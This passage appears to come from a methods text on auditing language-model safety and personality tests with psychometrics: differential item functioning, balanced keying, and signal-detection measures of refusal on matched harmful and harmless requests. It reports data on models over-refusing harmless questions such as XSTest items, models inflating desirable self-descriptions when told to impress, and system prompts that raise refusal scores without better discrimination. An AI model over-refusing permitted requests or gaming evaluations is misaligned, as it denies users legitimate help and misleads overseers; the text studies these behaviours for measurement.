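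#### Why the results suggest one main dimension

Zhang and colleagues fitted a single θ because one dimension dominated their factor analysis. After accounting for that dimension, they found that residuals for prompts in the same harm category correlated at only 0.027 on average, compared with 0.004 for prompts in different categories. The usual warning level is 0.2. Once a model's overall safety is known, a failure on one weapons prompt therefore does little to help predict how it will do on other weapons prompts.

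This conflicts less with the HarmBench audit than it first appears to. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench's harm topics, apart from copyright, often correlated between 0.65 and 0.85. Copyright was the clearest extra dimension in that audit, and MultiJail couldn't have revealed it because copyright isn't among its 18 harm categories.

### Whether item properties carry across languages

In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues tested whether an auditor could estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination in English and reuse the estimates in other languages. They used MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven.

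On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the rankings of MGSM items in 11 languages agreed at about 0.53 for difficulty, 0.41 for the guessing floor and 0.185 for discrimination. Unrelated rankings would score about 0.09, so the discrimination rankings barely agreed. An auditor who kept the most discriminating English items would be choosing almost at random for another language.

The effect on model rankings depended on the test. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the items using one language and compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking on the full test in another. For Global MMLU, the typical correlation between the rankings was 0.88 with the one-parameter formula and 0.73 with the three-parameter formula. For MGSM, it was about 0.95 or higher with every formula.

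Many items changed in difficulty across languages. Relative to English, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items showed differential item functioning (DIF). Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). Among items with DIF, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

The Global MMLU figure may be too high. Dhar and colleagues analyzed its six subject areas separately, each with about 67 items and about 17 anchors. An error in the anchors' average difficulty would shift all the other items in that area together and could flag many at once. Both tests measure capability, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to refusal items or to the largest models. They still show that an auditor should check translated items individually, even when the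 translated test ranks models in nearly the same order as the original.

### Comparing chatbots with people

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken and 40 quantitative items from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots took each test 20 times, and the researchers matched chatbots with people by their scores on the other items.

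The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 items. Logistic regression flagged 20, all among those 46, but for all 20 the two methods gave opposite results on whether the item favored chatbots or students. A complete reversal looks more like a labeling mistake than a disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it. The Mantel-Haenszel labels are more likely to be wrong. On chemistry item 16, for example, chatbots scored 92% and students 43%, but only logistic regression shows an advantage for the chatbots.

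Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test to see how often the statistical tests raise false alarms. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of people, so that there was no real group difference to find, and repeated the analysis 50 times for each exam. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three items whose scores had almost no correlation with the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). They therefore recommend logistic regression, applied only to items where this correlation is at least 0.20.

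They also conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel test is too noisy, but their counts don't really support this. Across both exams, the test flagged about 3% of items per placebo run, below the 5% its significance level allows. The noise they describe comes mostly from testing many items without correcting for the number of tests.

A placebo test would also be useful in an alignment audit if the auditor keeps related models together when forming the placebo groups. The placebo groups here were made up of unrelated people, while the chatbot group consisted of repeated runs of six models, so the placebo test may understate how large chance differences can be.

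Two chemistry experts then read the items that logistic regression had flagged. They concluded that chatbots did relatively well on questions governed by formal rules and relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. This is plausible, but the experts knew which group each item favored and didn't review any unflagged items. Subtle wording and long calculations may be just as common in the items where people and chatbots performed alike.

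### Separating refusals from opinions

A group difference can also arise because one group declines to answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, addressed this by using item response theory in two stages. They asked models to rate their agreement with 105 political statements. The first stage estimated the tendency to decline, and the second estimated the political leaning of the remaining answers.

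ChatGPT 3.5 declined to take a position 92.55% of the time, and a small Llama model declined 55.02% of the time. Versions of ChatGPT that Wachter and colleagues had trained to express left- or right-wing views declined less than 2% of the time. Wachter and colleagues argue from this that earlier studies overstated the political bias of standard models. But ChatGPT took a position on only about eight statements in a typical run, and those answers are little evidence of how it would have answered the rest.

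Wachter and colleagues mention that item response theory can detect differential item functioning (DIF), which they consider an advantage, but they report no DIF test. Their six models were all versions of ChatGPT or Llama, so a comparison of the two families would have included almost no independent models. With a larger pool of models, an auditor could first test whether two developers' models differ in how often they decline each statement, and then compare the leanings of those that answer.

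### What a flag means

Evidence from school testing suggests that items flagged for differential item functioning (DIF) are often not defective. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared.

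Many of the influential words were terms from the school subjects being tested. "Narrator" and "summarize" were associated with items that favored girls, and "growth" and "decay" with items that favored boys. Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the differential item functioning (DIF) reflects smaller skills, such as writing, that the tests included on purpose. Other words, such as "a" and "two", appeared to be noise.

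DIF tests tend to flag whichever kind of item is in the minority. Suppose a test has 10 writing items and 90 others, and girls do better at writing than boys with the same total score. If the girls get 0.9 more writing items right on average, the boys must get 0.9 more of the others right, because the totals are equal. The gap averages 9 percentage points per writing item but 1 point per other item. A DIF test would probably flag the writing items, although nothing is wrong with them.

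By the same arithmetic, if a test had 95 congruent items and five opposed ones, the opposed items would show gaps 19 times as large as those on the congruent items. An auditor therefore can't tell which items are at fault by looking at which ones are flagged.

A word that predicts differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't necessarily cause it. Maeda and Lu point out that if "read the following story" predicts DIF, deleting the phrase may change nothing, because one group may be better at reading stories. Similarly, if items containing "malware" show DIF between different developers' models, the cause could be the word itself or a real difference in how the models handle cybercrime.

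### Finding the cause of a flag

An auditor can distinguish a scoring fault, an irrelevant heuristic and a legitimate sub-trait by checking for them in this order:

1. **Confirm the difference.** Merge near-duplicate models, compare the direction of the flag with the raw pass rates, and run a placebo test. If chance could easily explain the difference, record the item as undetermined.
2. **Check the scoring.** Read the prompt and any translation to make sure that the rewarded answer is still the right one. Then have someone score responses from both groups without knowing who developed the models, and try a second judge and a second cut-off. If the gap closes, the fault lies in the scoring.
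3. **Look for a pattern.** Compare the item's earlier labels, such as congruent or opposed, with those of the other flagged items. Mix flagged and unflagged items together and ask a reader who doesn't know which are which to predict where the groups will differ.
4. **Match on a narrower score.** If the gap closes, the item probably shares its cause with others of the same type. That cause could still be either a sub-trait or a heuristic that all of those items trigger.
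5. **Change the suspected feature but keep the request the same.** A gap that depends on the wording points to a heuristic, and one that persists across wordings points to a sub-trait.
6. **Compare the sub-trait with the claim.** It is legitimate only if the auditor's definition of the trait includes it. Refusing to reproduce song lyrics might belong in a score for following company policy, but it hardly belongs in a score for refusing dangerous requests.

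Suppose a flagged item asks for a script that secretly copies a coworker's saved passwords to another computer. Over repeated runs, developer A's models refuse 85% of the time and developer B's equally matched models 50%. When a person rescores the responses, the rates become 84% and 55%, because the judge had misread some of B's refusals. Scoring errors therefore account for 6 points of the 35-point gap.

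The auditor then rewrites the request to ask for a script that "steals" the coworker's passwords. If B's rate rises to 83% while A's stays at about 85%, B's models were probably relying on the alarming word. If B's models still refuse only 55% of the time and also do worse on other cybercrime requests, they probably have a real weakness in refusing cybercrime. The auditor should report that weakness, since it is part of what a refusal test is supposed to measure.

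## Writing items on which trait and heuristic disagree

Comparing models can't expose a heuristic that they all share, and no analysis of the responses can separate a heuristic from the trait if both lead to the same answer on every item. In both cases the auditor needs items on which the trait and the heuristic lead to different answers, and will usually have to write them.

Personality questionnaires have a similar problem with acquiescence. If every statement on a neuroticism scale described a worry, people who agree with everything would look neurotic. Psychologists therefore mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things"), with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool"). A scale with equal numbers of both has balanced keying.

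### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used this design on language models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Apart from random noise, they assume that

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the trait, and k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias, b, is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the statement. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

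forward mean F = θ + b  
reverse mean R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two means and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2  
b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items of a 1-to-5 neuroticism scale and 3.9 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.3, so the trait estimate is 3.3, slightly above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.2, which is 1.2 points above the midpoint, so the bias toward agreement is 1.2 points.

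An auditor who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.5. Using only the reverse-keyed items, the auditor would reverse the raw score of 3.9, as usual, and report 2.1. The same model would look very anxious or fairly calm depending on which items the auditor chose.

Reverse-keyed items are easy to score with the wrong sign. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models that answer surveys in place of people, reran an earlier audit. It found that the audit hadn't reversed the models' answers to 13 reverse-keyed items, although the human answers were stored already reversed. Correcting this changed which language model scored best. The earlier audit had also measured acquiescence as the mean answer to forward-keyed items minus the mean answer to reverse-keyed items. That difference is zero for a respondent who agrees with everything and large for one who follows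 the content, so it measures nearly the opposite of acquiescence.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, ten of them proprietary, on 29 instruments, each a scale or task meant to measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had completed, and 24 from a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk that 1,507 people had completed. Each item had the same wording for the models as for the people and appeared in a new conversation.

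The correlation between mean answers to forward and reverse items should be negative if people or models differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. On the five personality traits, it ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. When noise is small, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

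Five models gave the same answer to every item, which is the most extreme bias possible. Without them, the correlations would imply a share of 78% to 87%, so these five models don't explain the result.

The bias share describes differences between models, not the strength of the trait in any one of them. If every developer had trained its models to be equally agreeable, bias could account for nearly all the remaining differences even though the trait was real. Similar training probably isn't the whole explanation here, because the models also clustered near the midpoint on every trait. But an auditor who found a high bias share on a refusal test would have to consider whether the models were about equally inclined to refuse.

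Stronger models were less biased, though the evidence is mixed. Among the 46 open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, size correlated only weakly with less bias (−0.14 to −0.25 between size and bias), and the correlation was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

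Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with the average human profile, which makes the proprietary models look worse (an average bias of 0.23, against 0.09). But averaging over people cancels out biases in opposite directions, so the comparison with the median person seems fairer. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and the tests took place in April and May 2026, before the current leading models came out.

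Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so the bias doesn't look like a simple habit of pleasing the user. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire.

### Why consistent answers can mislead

Test developers often check whether the items on a scale correlate with each other. A common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when scores on many items rise and fall together. People usually read a high value as evidence of a coherent trait.

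A shared bias produces the same correlations. After reverse scoring, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, whereas in a pair with opposite keying the bias pushes the scores apart. If a fraction p of a long scale is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between items is

trait variance + bias variance × (1 − 2p)²

Bias counts fully toward apparent consistency on an all-forward scale but contributes nothing on a balanced one. If bias made up 84% of the systematic variation, balancing the scale would remove 84% of the covariance, but balancing would hardly matter if bias made up 9%, as it did for neuroticism in people.

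The results of Meyer and colleagues follow this pattern. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the items were almost uncorrelated for models, and alpha fell as low as −0.52. The pattern held under all ten ways of presenting the items and was about equally strong in smaller and larger models. An auditor should therefore not treat a high alpha on an all-congruent refusal test as evidence that the test measures a single tendency to refuse harm.

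Behavioral tasks had the same problem. If option B is always the riskier of two gambles, a model that always picks B looks risk-seeking. Putting the riskier gamble under A half the time reveals the habit. When the tasks were balanced this way, the apparent consistency of the models' choices largely disappeared.

In one of the two tasks used to compare forward and reverse scores, the keying coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a model that really is cautious about gains and bold about losses could appear to prefer one label. The lotteries task doesn't have this confound, according to the paper's methods section.

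### Reversing an item without negating it

The easiest way to reverse a statement is to insert "not", but language models handle negation unreliably. A model that overlooks "not" will agree with both versions and appear to have a bias. To check whether this explained their result, Meyer and colleagues dropped every reverse-keyed personality item that contained a negation. The correlations between forward and reverse means changed by only −0.03 to +0.08.

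Negated questions can also be ambiguous. Braun points out that "yes" to "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" may mean either that the clause is valid or that it isn't. In English, all five models gave fewer "no" answers to this form than to "Do you agree?". GPT-4o's count fell from 1,977 to 1,790, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1,115 to 862.

Reversing an item's content is safer than negating it. An auditor can ask whether a company met its sales target and whether it missed it, instead of whether it met the target and whether it did not meet it. An honest model should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Where no natural opposite exists, the auditor can switch the order of the answer options or the direction of the scale on half the items. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale in this way but haven't tested it. They did test reversing the scale on all items, which didn't help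 because the bias and the trait remained confounded.

### Faulty questionnaires or no stable traits

These results could mean that human questionnaires don't suit language models, or that the models have no stable traits. Meyer and colleagues leave the question open. Statements such as "I like to go to parties" assume a body and a social life, so a model's answer may not mean much. But models also adapt to context so readily that little in their behavior may persist apart from what developers deliberately train.

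Better wording doesn't seem to be enough. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found that the content of human personality items was unsuitable for models, but that adapted items could be made suitable. They then gave the best of five candidate inventories to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92.

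There is also evidence that models differ in stable ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They split each rating into four parts: the word's average rating across models, the model's general tendency to rate words high or low, the model's particular response to that word, and noise. If a word's average rating is 2 and a model usually rates words 0.5 higher than the others do, but consistently rates this word 4, the remaining 1.5 points are particular to that model and word.

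This last component made up 16.9% of the variation on average, compared with less than 0.04% in simulated data without it. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. So models have stable individual response patterns that general bias can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that these patterns predict behavior in conversation.

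The studies suggest that human personality scales describe differences between models poorly, but they don't suggest that models have no dispositions. Refusal is a more promising trait to measure, partly because auditors can observe it directly instead of asking a model to describe itself.

### Harmful and harmless requests with the same alarming words

Balanced keying also applies to refusal. A model that recognizes harm should refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one that contains the same alarming words. A habit of reacting to those words makes a model more likely to refuse both. The harmful request therefore serves as a forward-keyed item and the harmless one as a reverse-keyed item.

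*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings, such as one asking where to buy a can of coke. Others apply a violent word to a harmless target, as in gutting a fish, or put the violence in a game. Röttger and colleagues then edited these questions slightly to make 200 harmful counterparts, for example by changing killing a Python process (a running program) to killing a person. Some harmful questions serve as the counterpart of two harmless ones.

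Refusal rates varied widely with the kind of resemblance. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 outright refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games, but only 3 of the 25 that asked for public information about well-known people or institutions.

Measuring how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones requires its refusal rates on both. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank A first, although B is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

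### Measuring separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, expresses this difference as a number. It assumes each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average than harmless ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models should act, defines d′ (d-prime) as the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the distributions.

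If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F is the share of harmless requests refused, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. As in the questionnaire formulas, the difference measures how much the model responds to content, and the sum measures its general lean.

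For model A, d′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or 1.39, and c is −0.95. For model B, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56, and c is 0. If B kept its d′ but lowered its threshold until it also refused 95% of harmful requests, it would refuse about 18% of harmless ones, compared with A's 60%.

A high d′ alone doesn't make a model safe. A model that refused half of all harmful requests and one in 1,000 harmless ones would have a d′ of 3.09, higher than B's, but would still help with the other half of the harmful requests. The auditor should report both refusal rates alongside d′ and c.

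The refusal rates that Röttger and colleagues published show how the two measures can move separately. The last two columns are calculated from them, counting only full refusals:

| Model (2023) | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
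| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt mostly raised its threshold. Mistral's safety prompt greatly lowered its threshold and also seems to have improved its separation, but the d′ without the prompt is imprecise because it depends on only two refusals of harmless questions.

In a more recent example, almost only the threshold changed. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt raised one model's refusals of XSTest's harmful questions from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions from 13.2% to 24.0%. The model's d′ rose only slightly, from 1.34 to 1.49, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04. On the harmful questions alone, the change would look like a large safety improvement.

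Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models with 72 system prompts. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that told the model to put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that told it to put answering first, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. Prompt type also affected d′, which averaged 2.46 with answer-first prompts and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence. But after allowing for the model and the prompt's level of detail, prompt type explained only about 8% of the remaining variation in d′, compared with 29% for c, and the differences in d′ varied in direction across models. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, without significantly changing d′. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on harmful prompts by changing its system prompt, without making it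 better at recognizing harm.

Their experiment has some weaknesses. Of the 600 harmful requests given to most of the models, 400 came from HarmBench and had no harmless counterpart, so d′ may partly reflect differences in style between the two datasets. The analysis counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. One person who checked 105 responses agreed with the automated labels on only 68.6% of them.

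### Limits of d′

The formula gives an infinite value if a model refuses every harmful request or no harmless ones. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth take this correction from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), and the table above includes it.

The correction makes the highest possible d′ depend on the number of requests. A model that made no mistakes would score 3.57 on eight harmful and 20 harmless requests, but 5.69 on XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. An auditor should therefore compare d′ only between models tested on the same requests. Three of the leading models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests under each prompt, so an auditor can't fairly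 rank their d′ values against those of the other models.

Detecting even moderate differences requires a fair number of pairs. With 100 requests of each kind, model B's d′ of 2.56 has a margin of error of about ±0.5.

The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. If it doesn't, moving the threshold changes the calculated d′ even though the model separates the two kinds as well as before. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a check that doesn't need this assumption. Within each set of requests, it compares the number that changed from answered to refused with the number that changed the other way. If the model newly refuses 12 harmless requests and newly answers only three, it has become more likely to refuse harmless requests, whatever the shape of the distributions.

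Finally, pairs that all contain alarming words can't distinguish a keyword habit from a general reluctance to answer, because both lower the threshold. XSTest also has few harmful requests in bland language, so a model that helps with these could still do well. The auditor can solve both problems by adding pairs without alarming words:

| Pairs | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
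| With alarming words | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| With bland words | 60% | 13% | 1.38 | 0.44 |

This invented model distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones about equally well in both sets. The alarming words lower its threshold by about 1.4, which is a direct estimate of the keyword habit. If the model were just reluctant in general, the two thresholds would be similar.

### Pairs that differ in more than harm

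A pair of requests is a fair test only if harm is the main difference between them. For example, requests about killing a process and killing a person share a verb, but one is about computing and the other about violence, so a model could separate them by topic without considering what the user wants to do.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping the named event or institution the same and changing only the requested act, from factual explanation in the harmless version to advocacy or persuasion in the harmful one. But if every harmless request begins with "explain" and every harmful one with "argue", a model can get a high d′ by reacting to the verb.

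Protective wording is another cue. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used a language model to write 200 pairs of requests on shared topics, with 12 to 14 words per request. The instructions excluded harmless requests such as "Explain security measures to prevent...", because models almost never refuse them. Harmless requests with more ambiguous wording drew refusals 18% to 20% of the time. An auditor who suspects that a model complies too readily when it sees protective words can test this by writing a harmful request with a stated protective purpose.

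The difficulty of the harmless requests therefore affects d′ as much as the model does. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests has a d′ of 3.6 if it refuses 1% of the harmless ones and 2.2 if it refuses 19%. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Llama 2 models, which had refused relatively few prompts in the original pool, refused far more of the selected ones, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate was more stable. So the choice of harmless prompts can change how models compare as well as their absolute scores.

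Large collections still need careful pairing. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, but only 600 toxic ones as a check, so it is better suited to measuring false refusals than to calculating d′ on matched pairs. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists two paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, that came after XSTest. An auditor can start from these, but should have someone read each pair and list every difference between the two requests besides harm. Reversing an incidental difference, such as which request is longer, in half the pairs keeps it from favoring one side.

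Röttger and colleagues also caution that passing XSTest doesn't prove a general strength, although failing it reveals a weakness. Its items are single English questions that have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained newer models on them.

### Choosing between equally desirable answers

Balanced keying can't remove a bias that depends on the content of the items. A model that always gives the answer that looks best will agree with "Respect others" and disagree with "Cut others to pieces". Both answers raise its agreeableness score, so the formula for θ counts this bias as agreeableness. An honesty questionnaire would have the same problem.

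Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this tendency by giving models the same questionnaire with instructions either to answer as honestly as possible or to make a really good impression. The difference between the two sets of scores shows how easily a model can improve its apparent personality. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered as 50 invented people with preset personality profiles.

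To make faking harder, Okada and colleagues arranged 60 statements in 30 pairs, each joining two equally desirable statements about different traits. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another was "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". The model indicated on a seven-point scale which statement was more accurate. Two language models had rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and the ratings within each pair differed by at most 0.18. Ratings obtained the same way for a sample of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

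When the models rated each statement separately, the instruction to make a good impression significantly shifted scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, scores shifted significantly for only four. The matched-pair scores reproduced the assigned personality profiles less accurately, although most models stayed above a correlation of 0.50. Some of this loss in accuracy may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

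The experiment shows that matched pairs are hard to fake on request. It provides weaker evidence about models that try to look good without being told to, because that tendency could affect answers under both instructions and cancel out in the comparison.

An auditor could use the same format for alignment traits. For example, a model might have to choose between admitting a mistake in its earlier answer, which indicates honesty, and warning that a request could hurt someone else, which indicates caution. Neither is obviously the choice the evaluator wants.

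If each of 30 such choices gives one point to either honesty or caution, the scores can show that a model favors honesty over caution, but not that it is more honest than another model. This is because the two scores always add up to 30. Suppose one model has an honesty level of 3 and a caution level of 1, while another has levels of 1 and −1. Honesty is two units higher than caution in both, so the models make the same choices and get the same scores, even though the first has more of both traits.

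Okada and colleagues avoid this problem by using Thurstonian item response theory. They assume that a statement's appeal is its discrimination times the respondent's trait level, and that the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. If the honesty statement has a discrimination of 2 and the caution statement 1, the difference is 6 − 1 = 5 for the first model and 2 − (−1) = 3 for the second. The models' expected answers now differ, and the software can use such differences to estimate each model's trait level on a common scale.

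This works only to the extent that the discriminations differ. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end, because a desirable statement wouldn't match an undesirable one. So a model that was better on every trait would answer much like one that was worse on every trait. This insensitivity is probably part of why the pairs resist faking, since a model trying to look good also shifts its answers toward the desirable end of every trait at once. But the insensitivity could be a serious drawback for comparing models, because Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five personality traits rose and fell almost together. For now, matched pairs are better suited to showing which of two good qualities a model puts first than how much of either it has.

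## Deciding which items to keep, repair or drop

Deleting every item flagged as suspect is the simplest rule, but it can change what the test measures. Suppose 15 of 100 refusal items concern cybercrime, and a test for differential item functioning (DIF) flags ten of them because one developer's models are weaker there. Deleting all ten would reduce cybercrime from 15% of the test to under 6% and hide the weakness that caused the flags. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, makes the general point that the choice of items defines the construct.

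### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item | The difference could be chance, or it belongs to the trait | The cause may remain uncertain |
| Repair it | The scoring rule, judge or translation is at fault | A rewritten prompt needs new responses |
| Move it to a sub-score | It measures something useful outside the main trait | Short sub-scores are imprecise |
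| Pair it with an opposed item | A heuristic earns the rewarded answer | Someone has to write and test the new item |
| Model the group difference | Something irrelevant makes the item harder for one group | It can hide a real weakness |
| Drop it | No rewarded answer is defensible, or the content is outside the claim | The test covers less |

Repair should usually come first, because the auditor can often fix a scoring fault by rejudging saved responses. Rewriting the prompt takes more work, since every model has to answer the new version, which may be harder or easier than the old one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that scoring had a large effect, and that benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Suspect items in the last three categories particularly need a second judge.

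HarmBench's copyright items are good candidates for a sub-score. They seem to depend mostly on what a model has memorized, but Stewart and colleagues point out that refusing them still matters because reproducing protected text can expose a developer to real harm. A separate score keeps that information, but it needs enough items to be precise. If a model passes 80% of 25 items, the margin of error is about ±16 points.

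Pairing applies to many items that no test has flagged. If a refusal test is mostly congruent, its typical items most need opposed partners.

Modeling the group difference means giving the item a separate difficulty for each group. If an item with a discrimination of 1 is 0.8 units harder for the focal group, the analysis treats a 50% pass rate in that group as equal to 69% in the reference group. This adjustment may be fair if a clumsy translation caused the difference, but it would be a mistake if the focal models really do help with the harmful request more often. The method also needs more models than most comparisons of developers include.

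An auditor who drops an item should try to replace it with a sound one on the same subject, so that the test still covers what the claim covers.

### Finding real errors from item statistics

Reading thousands of items takes a lot of work, so researchers use response patterns to decide which to read first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for items that correlated weakly or negatively with the rest of a benchmark. If one ability drives all the responses, a model that passes one item should be more likely to pass the others, so a negative correlation suggests a fault in the item.

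They ranked the items in nine benchmarks this way, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the reviewed items had real flaws. For comparison, an earlier review of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had found faults in 88 of 997 questions, about 9%. The new method led an expert to 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K.

The faults were ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. On one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, used heavy slang to request a graphic novel character, with "bird" meaning a woman. The item was meant to test for harmful stereotypes, but models did better on it if they wrote about an actual bird. An auditor could repair the first item by changing the grader and the second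 by rewriting the prompt.

Land and Bikel (2026) describe a newer method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. For each item, they fit one curve on which the strongest models approach a 100% chance of giving the rewarded answer, and another on which that chance falls to zero. If the second fits better, the item may reward the wrong answer. They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items, including several safety sets. Excluding items with no single defensible answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels.

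Of the 874 items that fit the second curve better, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures rely on reference labels from a strong language model, which may make the same mistakes as the other strong models whose disagreement triggered the flags. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, was 91.5% accurate in its top 200.

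Both methods need a varied pool of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations. In Land and Bikel's data, accuracy in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 85% with 15.

### When screening deletes the evidence

The same statistics can be misleading when a heuristic also affects the responses. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that sound items can correlate negatively if a second dimension helps models on some items and hurts them on others. A heuristic that helps on congruent items and hurts on opposed ones is one such dimension.

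Suppose a test has 80 congruent and 20 opposed items, all with a discrimination of 1. The heuristic varies more across models than the trait does, with a variance of 4 for h and 1 for θ, and the two are independent. Leaving out difficulty, which is the same for every model, the log-odds of passing are θ + h on a congruent item and θ − h on an opposed one. Their total over the test is

80(θ + h) + 20(θ − h) = 100θ + 60h

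Each item's covariance with this total is then

congruent: (100 × 1) + (60 × 4) = 340  
opposed: (100 × 1) − (60 × 4) = −140

For pass/fail items of average difficulty, these covariances correspond to correlations of about 0.63 and −0.24 with the rest of the test. A rule that removes negatively correlated items would therefore keep all 80 congruent items and delete all 20 opposed ones, which are the only items that expose the heuristic.

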